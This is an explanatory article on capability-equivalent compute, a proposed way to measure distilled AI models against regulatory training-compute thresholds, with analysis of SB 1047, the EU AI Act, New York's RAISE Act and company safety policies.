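# Capability-equivalent compute as a threshold measure for distilled models

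## What capability-equivalent compute means

Capability-equivalent compute is the least computation a developer would need to train a model from scratch, by a stated method, to the same level of performance as a given AI model. It matters mostly for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model and so need far less training of their own than their performance suggests. Several laws place duties on developers once a model's training passes a set amount of computation, and a distilled model can fall below that threshold while performing like models well above it. No law in force appears to use capability-equivalent compute, and the measure has no settled name. The most similar measures are called "adjusted compute" in research and "effective compute" in the safety policies of some AI companies.

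### Training compute and thresholds

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers in a computer. Training compute is the total number of such operations that go into training a model, and for a language model a short formula gives a fair estimate of it:

$$C = 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and $D$ is the number of tokens, the word fragments it trains on. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) break down the factor of 6 in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*. Running the model on one token (the forward pass) takes about 2 operations per parameter, and working out how each parameter should change (the backward pass) takes about 4. A finished model that produces text or probabilities needs only the forward pass, which takes about $2ND$ operations.

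The formula is less accurate for small models that process long passages, because the operations it leaves out become significant. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, used a corrected version for this reason. The corrected version approaches the simple one as models grow, so the simple one is adequate for large models.

The example from here on is a student (a model that learns from a teacher) with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its training takes $6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. This is the student's own compute, which excludes any compute that went into the teacher.

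Laws use compute thresholds, such as $10^{25}$ FLOP in the EU AI Act and $10^{26}$ in American rules, because compute tends to rise with capability and risk, developers can count it early, and outsiders can verify it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) takes these reasons from earlier work. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI after training, calls this kind of threshold a pre-screen. The threshold picks out the models that deserve a closer look and spares smaller developers the burden. The example student reaches 60 percent of the European threshold and 6 percent of the American one.

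Compute helps predict performance because models follow scaling laws. Developers track a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token of text. As they enlarge the model and its training data, the loss falls quickly at first and then more slowly towards a floor, called the irreducible loss. The fall is regular enough for a fitted formula to predict it. Busbridge and colleagues trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and their formulas matched the observed losses to within about 1 percent. For a given amount of compute, the split between model size and training data that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal. A common rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter.

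A developer can train a series of models by one fixed method and plot their loss against the compute used to train them. Laboratories normally use the resulting curve to predict the loss that a planned amount of compute will produce. Capability-equivalent compute is based on reading the curve in reverse, to find how much compute the method would have needed to reach an observed loss.

### How distillation works

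Ordinary training corrects a model towards the single token that actually came next in the text. In one form of distillation the correction runs towards the teacher's whole list of probabilities for every token that might have come next. The student minimises

$$-\sum_x P_T(x)\,\log P_S(x)$$

summed over the vocabulary, where $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models from Google, gives this as the objective for the family's smaller models.

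Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, explained why a teacher's full list of probabilities is more useful to a student than the answer alone. Given a photograph of a BMW, a good classifier assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a much smaller one, and the ratio between them reflects part of what the classifier has learned about which things look alike. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146, but the smaller network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they adjusted a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. A student can evidently learn things from its teacher that its own training examples don't contain.

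The other form of distillation needs only text from the teacher. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, had a translation model translate its training sentences again, then trained a smaller model on those translations as if they were correct. A student with two layers of 500 units roughly matched a teacher with four layers of 1,000. When each model chose the most likely word at every step, the student scored 4.2 points higher on BLEU, a standard translation score, than a baseline without distillation. The method works even when the teacher's probabilities are unavailable, as with a commercial model that outsiders can only query. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, attribute much of the method's popularity to this.

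Developers now combine the two. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba first trained six smaller models on text that larger models had written. The smaller models then wrote their own answers and learned to match a larger model's probabilities on those answers. This second step is called on-policy distillation. It is useful because the teacher can guide the student from the point where it makes a mistake, whereas a fixed set of teacher answers would not include that mistake (Song and Zheng, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, 2026).

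### Why own compute understates a student

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published an essay with writers from Google DeepMind on how these methods affect compute-based policy. Producing a distilled model takes compute to train the teacher, to generate the teacher's probabilities, and to train the student. The essay argues that policies typically count only the student's training, although the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. It cites Meta, which distilled the mid-sized and small Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. It makes a related point about synthetic text. Generating this text for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of the pretraining budget, which the essay describes as an extreme case. The essay is right about what a model's own compute leaves out, but its claim about policy is somewhat too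 broad, since Casper and colleagues report that draft guidelines from the European Commission do count teacher models.

The essay's compute figure for DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, needs correcting. It says that DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's capability for 3 percent of the compute used to train the original BERT, but the 3 percent seems to come from a comparison with RoBERTa, a later and more heavily trained relative of BERT that was not the teacher. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) reports that the student took 8 graphics processors about 90 hours and that RoBERTa took 1,024 processors one day, which is 720 processor-hours against 24,576, or 2.9 percent. The paper does support the 97 percent, with a score of 77.0 against the teacher's 79.5 on a set of language-understanding tasks. However, the student began with half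 of the teacher's trained layers, and it scored 3.69 points lower when it started from random values instead, so part of its score came from reusing those layers rather than from distillation.

A recent case shows the gap more cleanly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek took Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and trained it further on answers from its own much larger reasoning model, R1. Wani and colleagues compared the model before and after. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 30.4 to 49, and on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 10 to 50.4. By their formulas and their estimate of 600 million tokens, the extra training took about $2.9 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, on top of some $7.5 \times 10^{23}$ for the original model. Own compute went up by about 0.004 percent. Even if the token estimate is ten times too low, no compute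 threshold would register the change. (Their headline claim, that distillation is over 2,000 times more efficient than training from scratch, compares the distillation step alone with a full pretraining run. The student had needed a pretraining run as well.)

### The definition

To turn this gap into a number, one needs a standard of comparison. The reference recipe is the architecture, data and training method of a series of models trained from scratch. Fitting their performance against their compute yields the reference curve, $P(C)$. If the student reaches performance $p_S$ on the same measure, its capability-equivalent compute is

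$$A = \min\{\,C : P(C) \ge p_S\,\}$$

or in words, the smallest $C$ for which the reference curve reaches the student's performance. Where the measure is loss, the inequality points the other way, because lower is better. Taking the smallest value matters where the curve is flat, since many budgets then give the same performance and only the cheapest of them is informative. Dividing $A$ by the student's own compute gives the equivalence ratio. The example student would need a ratio of 1.67 to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP, and one of 16.7 to reach $10^{26}$.

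$A$ is defined only relative to a recipe and a performance measure. The same student gets a different $A$ with a different curve or test, so more precise measurement of the student alone can't determine it.

A distilled model's capability-equivalent compute can vary widely with the test used to measure capability. DistilBERT trailed its teacher by 1.4 points at judging the sentiment of film reviews, but by 9.4 at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports a more extreme result. On Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which some speakers always lie, a student with 0.6 billion parameters outperformed the 8-billion-parameter base model that had taught it. Measured on those puzzles alone, the student might count as equal to a model many times its size, but a test of general knowledge would be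 unlikely to give the same result.

The recipe matters just as much, as the DeepSeek student shows. After distillation it outscored Llama 3.3 70B, which got 46.7 on the science questions and 22.5 on the mathematics after about $6.55 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of training. Taken at face value, that puts the student's equivalence ratio at nearly nine or more. But the student had learned from R1 to work through problems at length, and the larger Llama had no comparable training. A reference recipe that included reasoning training could well reach the student's scores with much less compute. The Epoch AI essay compares a similar pair, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1, which scored 48 and 77 percent respectively on GPQA Diamond. It guesses that reasoning training used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and argues that the same amount of additional pretraining would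 have achieved almost nothing. If so, a pretraining-only recipe would give o1 an enormous $A$, or none at all if its curve levels off below 77 percent, while a recipe with reasoning training might give a value close to o1's own compute.

Capability-equivalent compute also differs from the sum that Casper and colleagues recommend, which includes the compute used to train the teacher and generate data in the student's total. That sum measures the compute developers used, while $A$ estimates how much would be needed to reach the same performance by training from scratch.

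### Barnett's adjusted compute

The closest earlier definition is in Matthew Barnett's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (Epoch AI, 2023). Barnett studied how much developers gain by reusing an old model to train a new one, and defined adjusted compute as the compute a model trained from scratch would need to match the one that benefited from reuse. The value of reuse is the ratio $A/C$, adjusted compute over real compute, and reuse helps when the ratio exceeds 1. Barnett's definition of adjusted compute is essentially the one above, except that it doesn't require naming a recipe and a measure.

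Barnett then modelled a chain of models, one a year, each learning from the outputs of the last. The first starts from scratch, so $A_1 = C_1$. Real budgets grow by a factor $r$ each year, and after the first year

$$A_n = C_n + \alpha A_{n-1}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the previous model's adjusted compute that carries over. Dividing by $C_n$ turns this into a rule for the ratio: each year's ratio is 1 plus $\alpha/r$ times the year before's. Over many years it settles at $r/(r-\alpha)$.

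If budgets grow 4.2 times a year, the rate Barnett used for actual training runs, and $\alpha = 1$, so that nothing is lost in the handover, the ratio approaches a limit of $4.2/3.2 = 1.31$. The second model in the chain already has a ratio of 1.24. This is the "limited benefit" in the title. Last year's model is too small, relative to this year's budget, to contribute much.

Distillation into a smaller model reverses the order, so the larger training run comes first. Suppose that the teacher was trained from scratch and that training the student takes one-twentieth as much compute. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the same recurrence gives $A = C + 0.5 \times 20C = 11C$. For the example student, the teacher would have taken $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and $A$ is $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, well above the European threshold of $10^{25}$ but below the American threshold of $10^{26}$. The value of 0.5 is illustrative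 and isn't based on any measurement. Under these assumptions, the student would reach the European threshold with an $\alpha$ of about 0.03 and the American one with about 0.78. The conclusion that the student crosses the lower threshold is therefore fairly robust, but the recurrence can hardly settle whether it crosses the higher one without a measured value of $\alpha$.

This holds only if the addition is sound, and there are good reasons to doubt it. In the recurrence, every extra FLOP in the teacher adds the same amount to the student's figure. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss. Two teachers with equal loss should therefore produce equally good students, even if one teacher wasted half its compute, but the recurrence would assign a higher figure to that teacher's student.

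Busbridge and colleagues also observed that, past a certain point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, because the student can no longer imitate the teacher. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in models below 3 billion parameters, where the best teacher was about 2.5 times the size of the student. They then distilled larger models into 3-billion-parameter students. The student of a 7-billion-parameter teacher scored 22.5 on DROP, a reading test. The student of a 13-billion-parameter teacher scored 18.9, although that teacher had taken nearly twice the training compute and was much better at the test itself. An additive formula with any positive $\alpha$ cannot produce this drop.

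It also cannot produce a ratio below 1, though such ratios ought to occur. In the Apple experiments, ordinary training overtook distillation once the student had enough data or compute, so beyond that point distillation made the student worse than ordinary training would have. Even a model trained without a teacher can have a capability-equivalent compute below its actual training compute. The example student trains on 100 tokens per parameter, five times the compute-optimal rule of thumb. Developers often train small models this way because they are cheaper to run. The same model trained without distillation would probably score below $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP against a compute-optimal recipe, and distillation has to make up that deficit before it can raise the student's score above that figure.

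Barnett acknowledged that $\alpha$ might change with model scale and algorithmic progress, and the later Epoch AI essay concedes that researchers poorly understand how different uses of compute contribute to capability, let alone how they interact. When capability is measured by loss, however, $A$ can be estimated without $\alpha$. The scaling law that Busbridge and colleagues fitted predicts a student's loss from its size, its training tokens and its teacher's loss, and the reference curve converts that loss into an $A$ without assuming what share of the teacher's compute carries over.

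## What the measure can do in a rule, and the rules that have tried it

How accurate a capability-equivalent compute figure needs to be depends on how a rule uses it. A legislature could make coverage automatic, so that the developer of any model whose figure passes the threshold has the same duties as if the model had used that much compute. It could create a rebuttable presumption, under which the regulator treats the model as covered until the developer shows that it shouldn't be. Or it could use the figure only to trigger testing, and base the developer's duties on the test results.

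If the figure is twice as high as it should be, automatic coverage could impose the full set of duties on a model that ought to have none. A presumption would make the developer pay for the evidence to rebut it, and a testing trigger would require one round of tests. A figure that is too low does much the same harm under all three rules, because nobody examines the model.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) offer a principle for choosing between these roles: crude proxies for risk should carry light, provisional requirements, and better proxies can carry more burdensome ones. They consider raw training compute a very crude proxy because it is connected to risk through a chain of imperfect correlations, from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to risk. They therefore recommend it only as an initial filter. Regulators already use such filters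 in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

Capability-equivalent compute starts from performance, so it avoids the unreliable inference from compute to capability, but converting performance back into FLOP introduces its own error. By Heim and Koessler's principle, the measure is best suited to triggering tests. It could also support a presumption if the developer had a fair chance to reply, but automatic coverage would require a precision that nobody has yet demonstrated.

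### California's similar-performance clause

Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024, is probably the closest a legislature has come to adopting the measure. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that April, the March text covered any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP and any model that one could reasonably expect to have "similar performance capabilities as assessed by commonly used benchmarks".

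*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quotes the version of 16 May. By then the clause covered a model if its developer had used enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2024. Performance was measured by the benchmarks commonly used to assess the general performance of leading models. In terms of the definition above, the test was whether $A$ exceeded $10^{26}$, with the training methods of 2024 as the reference recipe and those benchmarks as the performance measure.

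The clause named no benchmarks and gave no rule for a model that matched the reference model on some tests and fell short on others. Pistillo and Villalobos also knew of no model above $10^{26}$ FLOP at the end of 2024 that could serve as the reference, so a developer would have had to extrapolate from smaller models to estimate how one would perform.

The May wording was also ambiguous for distilled models, because it tied expected performance to the quantity of compute used in training, which had to be "sufficiently large". The developer of a student model could argue that the model's performance came from the teacher and that no one would have expected it from the student's own training compute. A regulator could answer that the compute was evidently large enough for the method used.

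The words "in 2024" affected which models the clause would cover. The committee's analysis describes them as a drafting leftover that Wiener had agreed to remove, yet they appear in the May text. With them, the clause holds the standard of performance fixed while the compute needed to reach it falls. Suppose that better methods halve that compute every year. By 2027 a developer could match a $10^{26}$ FLOP model of 2024 with $1.25 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and the clause would cover the result. Without the date, the natural comparison is with a current model trained on $10^{26}$ FLOP, and the developer's model would fall well short. The clause would then mainly catch models that are unusually efficient for their time, including distilled models, instead of tracking a level of capability.

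Coverage was automatic, but the bill allowed an exemption. In the March text, a developer had to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as making a mass-casualty weapon significantly easier to build. If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury and avoided most of the other duties. If it couldn't, it had to protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down and adopt a written safety protocol. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

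The exemption also depended on the benchmarks. A developer could claim it in advance if its model would score lower than an already exempt model on all the relevant benchmarks and had no greater general capability. This condition is demanding for a distilled student, because a model that is weaker overall can still score higher on one benchmark, as the student that outscored its own teacher on logic puzzles did.

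The clause was well motivated, since a fixed compute threshold misses more and more models of a given strength as training methods improve, while a performance test still covers them. The exemption dealt with most false alarms, because the developer of a plainly harmless model could declare it harmless and proceed. The strongest argument against the clause was uncertainty. Developers can game benchmarks in either direction, people would have disputed which benchmarks counted, and a small company couldn't be sure whether the bill applied to it. A plain compute threshold avoids these problems. It also limits the law to expensive training runs for longer than a performance test would, because computing gets cheaper more slowly than training methods improve.

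However, the argument from expense works badly for distilled models. The cost of their own training understates what they can do, so a filter based on that cost exempts them.

The June 2024 text dropped the performance test, as its opponents wanted, and covered a model only if it used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP and that compute would cost more than $100 million at market prices. Heim and Koessler estimate that $10^{26}$ FLOP would cost about $70 million, under what they call an optimistic assumption about rental prices. At that price, a developer could have used about $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP before the bill applied. They also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning processors doubles every 2.1 years, which would raise the limit to about $2.8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP two years later, before any adjustment for inflation. The new text would therefore have exempted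 models with more and more compute over time, whereas the old clause would have covered models with less and less.

The final bill also covered "derivatives" of covered models, including copies with post-training modifications other than fine-tuning and copies combined with other software. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that this could have included distilled models. That reading seems strained, because these categories start from a copy of the covered model, and a distilled student is normally a separate model with its own parameters.

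The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message he asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and number of computations, or on the system's actual risks. The clause that legislators deleted in June was at least a step towards basing regulation on risk.

### Effective compute in company policies

AI companies have used a similar measure, effective compute, in a more modest role. In Heim and Koessler's description, it expresses a gain in performance as the increase in training compute needed to produce the same gain without better algorithms. For example, a model trained with twice the compute of GPT-4 might have four times its effective compute, as measured by test loss. Heim and Koessler note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could all use the measure to decide when to test a model under their safety policies.

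Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for new tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, defined as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning technique. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, later that year, called for tests after any increase of more than twofold. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, these multiples imply six rounds of testing at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. All three companies have since revised their policies.

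A company is well placed to use such a trigger because it has its earlier models, its scaling curves and full access to the new model. A mistake means one unnecessary or late round of tests. Heim and Koessler conclude that effective compute is currently best suited to internal use and recommend against using it in regulation. Regulators lack a standard method, access to the models and often the expertise. People can also disagree about which improvements in technique the definition should exclude.

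These triggers would rarely have caught a distilled model anyway. They depend on progress since the last model the company tested, and a student is usually weaker than its teacher, so if the company had already tested the teacher, the student would show no progress. Such triggers suit a company that wants to know when its most capable model has become dangerous. A statute also has to cover students distilled from another developer's model, so it needs an absolute figure to compare with a fixed threshold.

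### What the law counts in 2026

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will.

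Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, takes a broad view of "cumulative". It includes compute used for any activity meant to improve the model before deployment, and gives pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as examples. This could make a large difference to a distilled model. The example student used $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and needs another $4 \times 10^{24}$ to reach the threshold. If a teacher with $N_T$ parameters wrote all 10 trillion of its training tokens, the writing took about $2N_T \times 10^{13}$ FLOP, which reaches the missing amount when

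$$N_T = \frac{4 \times 10^{24}}{2 \times 10^{13}} = 2 \times 10^{11}$$

A teacher of 200 billion parameters would therefore be enough to bring the student under the presumption by ordinary counting. If the teacher generated only a tenth of the tokens, it would need 2 trillion parameters.

The recital does not mention the teacher's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that the Act does not address the reuse of models, although Casper and colleagues found that draft Commission guidelines did count teacher models. Counting that compute would put many more student models over the threshold.

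The Act also leaves room for an estimate based on performance. Article 51 allows the Commission to use suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks, to find that a model has high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute. The Commission can also amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators as algorithms improve. Capability-equivalent compute could plausibly serve as one of these indicators, as evidence for a decision about a particular model, without any change to the Act.

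California's second attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and contains no performance clause. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the law relies on recommendations to the legislature to keep its definitions up to date. A performance test would probably have to return through such a recommendation.

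New York went further for a short time. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covered models that used more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model that a developer produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to one of them, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

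This clause avoided any conversion into FLOP. It measured size by the teacher's compute, linked student to teacher by similarity of capability, and excluded small projects with the cost floor. At Heim and Koessler's price, which assumes $1.80 an hour for one Nvidia H100 processor, training the example student would have cost about $4.2 million, below the $5 million floor. The teacher in the earlier example, which used $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, would have cost $84 million, below its own $100 million test. Both models meet their cost tests once the rental price rises above $2.14 an hour. The price is the same for both because the teacher used 20 times the student's compute and its cost test is 20 times as high. The Act used average published cloud prices at the start of training, so a modest change in the rental market could have decided whether the same two models were covered.

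The definition had gaps as well. It named no test for "similar or equivalent" capabilities. It required the student to be smaller than the teacher, which excluded a large model that learns from a smaller one. "Supervised learning" clearly describes a student that imitates fixed answers from its teacher, but less clearly describes on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher grades them token by token. The main duties also applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, so a company that distilled a rival's model for $6 million, and had trained nothing else of that size, would have had none of them.

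*New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a critique by the law firm Burgher Gray, called the clause a "knowledge distillation trap". In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected more broadly that the bill placed duties on large models "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with legislators to change it.

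Hochul signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that they removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test. The December act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates that act's signing to 19 December, so the distillation clause may have been in effect for about a week.

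The replacement text from the New York State Senate (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's definition almost word for word. It counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. This includes the compute in another company's model if the developer builds on it, but nothing in the definition adds the compute behind another company's outputs if the developer trains a new model on them. For the DeepSeek student, the text would count the compute that Meta spent on the underlying Llama model and the tiny amount DeepSeek added, but none of the compute behind R1, the teacher that accounts for most of the improvement.

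New York's regulator has wider powers than California's. The amended act lets the Department of Financial Services make rules, and from 2028 an office within the department must report each year on developments and any changes it recommends to the act. The department could add reporting requirements, such as whether a developer used a teacher model. It is unlikely to be able to rewrite a definition that the legislature deliberately narrowed, so a new distillation clause would probably need another bill.

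### A fixed discount for distilled models

Heim and Koessler defend raw compute partly because they consider it hard to circumvent. For a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. They treat better algorithms as the natural progress of the field rather than as evasion. But distillation is a change of training method that any developer with a suitable teacher can make. Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer could exploit this by training a teacher above the threshold, never releasing it, and selling a student that falls below. Whether this works depends on whether the regulator checks for models that developers keep in-house.

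They propose two remedies. One is to cover every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, even if the teacher was never released. The other is to lower the threshold for distilled models by as much as distillation saves. They assume that distillation cuts compute by up to 10 times, which would reduce the European threshold to $10^{24}$ FLOP and the American one to $10^{25}$. The American figure is based on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the same arithmetic applies to the state laws. Lowering the threshold tenfold amounts to assuming that every student has an equivalence ratio of 10.

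The evidence for a factor of 10 is weak. For language models, it consists mainly of examples of students that are smaller than their teachers or took less compute. Orca, a Microsoft model with 13 billion parameters, took a tenth of the compute of ChatGPT, one of its teachers. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, and DistilBERT is 40 percent smaller. MiniMA, a student of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, took a fiftieth of its teacher's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos infer from such cases that a developer can match a teacher's capabilities with about a tenth of the compute.

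That inference requires the student to perform as well as the teacher, which the size comparison doesn't show. DistilBERT, for example, performed worse than BERT. The inference also requires the teacher to have been trained efficiently. If the teacher used far more compute than its performance needed, the ratio between teacher and student partly reflects that waste. Training compute also depends on the number of tokens as well as model size ($C = 6ND$), so a model a tenth of the size uses just as much training compute if it trains on ten times as many tokens.

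The comparison that matters is between a student and a model trained from scratch to the same performance. Pistillo and Villalobos plot one themselves, with data on a distillation method called MiniLLM. The best distilled models in their graph match the others with 60 percent less compute, which gives an equivalence ratio of

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.6} = 2.5$$

A discount on that basis would put the thresholds at $4 \times 10^{24}$ and $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, four times higher than they propose.

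Their other evidence does compare models at equal performance, but it comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. In kickstarting, an agent learns with help from trained agents, and in one experiment it matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. In "reincarnation", a new agent builds on an earlier one, and it needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match its predecessor but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass it. It is hard to know whether these savings carry over to language models. The authors concede that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings.

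Choosing a ratio of 2.5 or 10 does not change which thresholds the example student crosses. Its own compute of $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP is equivalent to $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ at the lower ratio and $6 \times 10^{25}$ at the higher, and both lie between the European and American thresholds. The choice matters under the European threshold for students that used between $10^{24}$ and $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and under the American threshold for those that used between $10^{25}$ and $4 \times 10^{25}$. The proposal would cover all of these students by using the ratio of 10, which its own best evidence does not support.

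A fixed discount still has the advantage that a developer can apply it before training begins. A generous discount might be a reasonable precaution if crossing the threshold led only to a notification or a round of tests. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated in late 2024 that fewer than 40 organisations had trained models above $10^{24}$ FLOP, a manageable number for a regulator, but they warned that it could grow quickly because distillation is cheap. The discount is hard to justify as a basis for automatic coverage because it treats poor and excellent student models alike.

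The teacher-based remedy has a similar flaw. It would cover a tiny student of a very large teacher even if the student had learned little, and it would miss a strong student whose teacher fell just below the threshold. New York's drafters evidently saw the first problem, since they added the capability test and the cost floor.

### Why convert capability into FLOP at all

A regulator needs a measurement of the student's performance before it can calculate $A$. Once it has one, the conversion into FLOP can look like a detour. The definition bears this out. If the reference curve $P(C)$ rises steadily and the threshold is $T$, then

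$$A \ge T \quad\text{exactly when}\quad p_S \ge P(T)$$

With a fixed curve and a fixed test, the student reaches the compute threshold exactly when it scores at least as high as a reference model trained with $T$ FLOP. In a single case, the regulator could therefore use the reference model's score as the threshold and reach the same verdict without calculating capability-equivalent compute.

Capability-equivalent compute gives the regulator a reason for setting the pass mark at a particular score. A legislature that has written $10^{25}$ FLOP into law has already decided, at least roughly, how strong a model must be before it deserves attention. The reference curve converts that decision into a score. Without the curve, the regulator would have to choose a pass mark arbitrarily and defend it against every developer whose model scored just above it. The conversion also supports equal treatment,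 meaning that developers of equally capable models should have the same duties, whichever technique they used. Pistillo and Villalobos give this as a reason for their similar proposal on fine-tuning.

A threshold in FLOP also outlasts any one benchmark. A pass mark on a benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly every question right, but the compute threshold can stay the same if someone tests the reference models on a new benchmark and fits a new curve. Heim and Koessler argue similarly that raw compute has a single dimension and lasts, while benchmarks go out of date quickly. They suggest that a well-standardised measure of effective compute, based on a fixed basket of benchmarks, could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance.

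They also give the best reason for caution, which is that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure behind it. A number that seems to combine compute and capability may look more complete than it is. The same is true of capability-equivalent compute. A student with an $A$ of $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on general benchmarks may be better or worse than that figure suggests at helping someone make a biological weapon.

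The objection is therefore strongest when a legislature is writing a new law to address a specific danger. Such a legislature would do better to test for that danger directly. The conversion is more useful when an existing law already sets its threshold in FLOP and has to be applied fairly to models that reached the same performance by another route.

### A figure that arrives after training

A more practical difficulty is that developers can measure performance only once there is a model to test. They can work out training compute in advance from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, and have to do so anyway to budget for the run. Heim and Koessler count this among the main advantages of compute thresholds, because some precautions are useful only if they begin early. For example, a developer should secure a model against theft while it is still in training. The EU's two-week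 notification rule also relies on compute being known in advance. Recital 112 explains that providers allocate compute beforehand and so can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold.

SB 1047's drafters dealt with this by asking for a forecast. Their clause depended on what one could "reasonably expect" of a model, which a developer could judge before training. Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of capability highly unreliable, with good reason for benchmark scores in 2024. Distilled models are easier to forecast, however, at least when the measure is loss, because the developer can measure the existing teacher's loss and predict the student's with the formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted. The formula is accurate enough to give a provisional value of $A$ before training starts, although a small error in loss can become a much larger error in compute.

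A developer could then replace the provisional figure with a measured one. If the forecast turned out too low, the rule would need a way to deal with a developer that had unknowingly trained a covered model. The March text of SB 1047 included a workable provision for a similar mistake. A developer that wrongly but in good faith judged its model safe remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other requirements.

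Many duties don't need an early figure. New York's amended act requires a transparency report before or at the time of deployment, and California's law has a similar requirement. A measurement taken between training and release would be in time for both. Only the duties that protect a model during training and internal use depend on early notice. When a developer distils its own frontier model, those duties will often already apply to the teacher, which is usually the more dangerous model if stolen. That leaves a gap for developers who distil someone else's model and have no covered model of their own. For them, a measured figure may come too late to prevent a theft during training, and only a forecast or a fixed discount can give early warning.

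### When nobody knows the teacher's compute

Several of these rules depend on how much compute went into the teacher. New York's December text required the teacher to have used more than $10^{26}$ operations. Pistillo and Villalobos's first remedy needs a similar figure, as does any sum that includes the teacher's training. Often the figure isn't available. Pistillo and Villalobos note that developers do not publish compute estimates for many models, and a company that distils a commercial model through its public interface may not know how much compute the model took to train. A regulator may not be able to find out either. Burgher Gray point out that New York's attorney general has no practical means of obtaining records from a Chinese developer without a presence in the United States. If that developer's model were the teacher, a rule based on the teacher's compute might be unenforceable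 even if the student were trained in New York.

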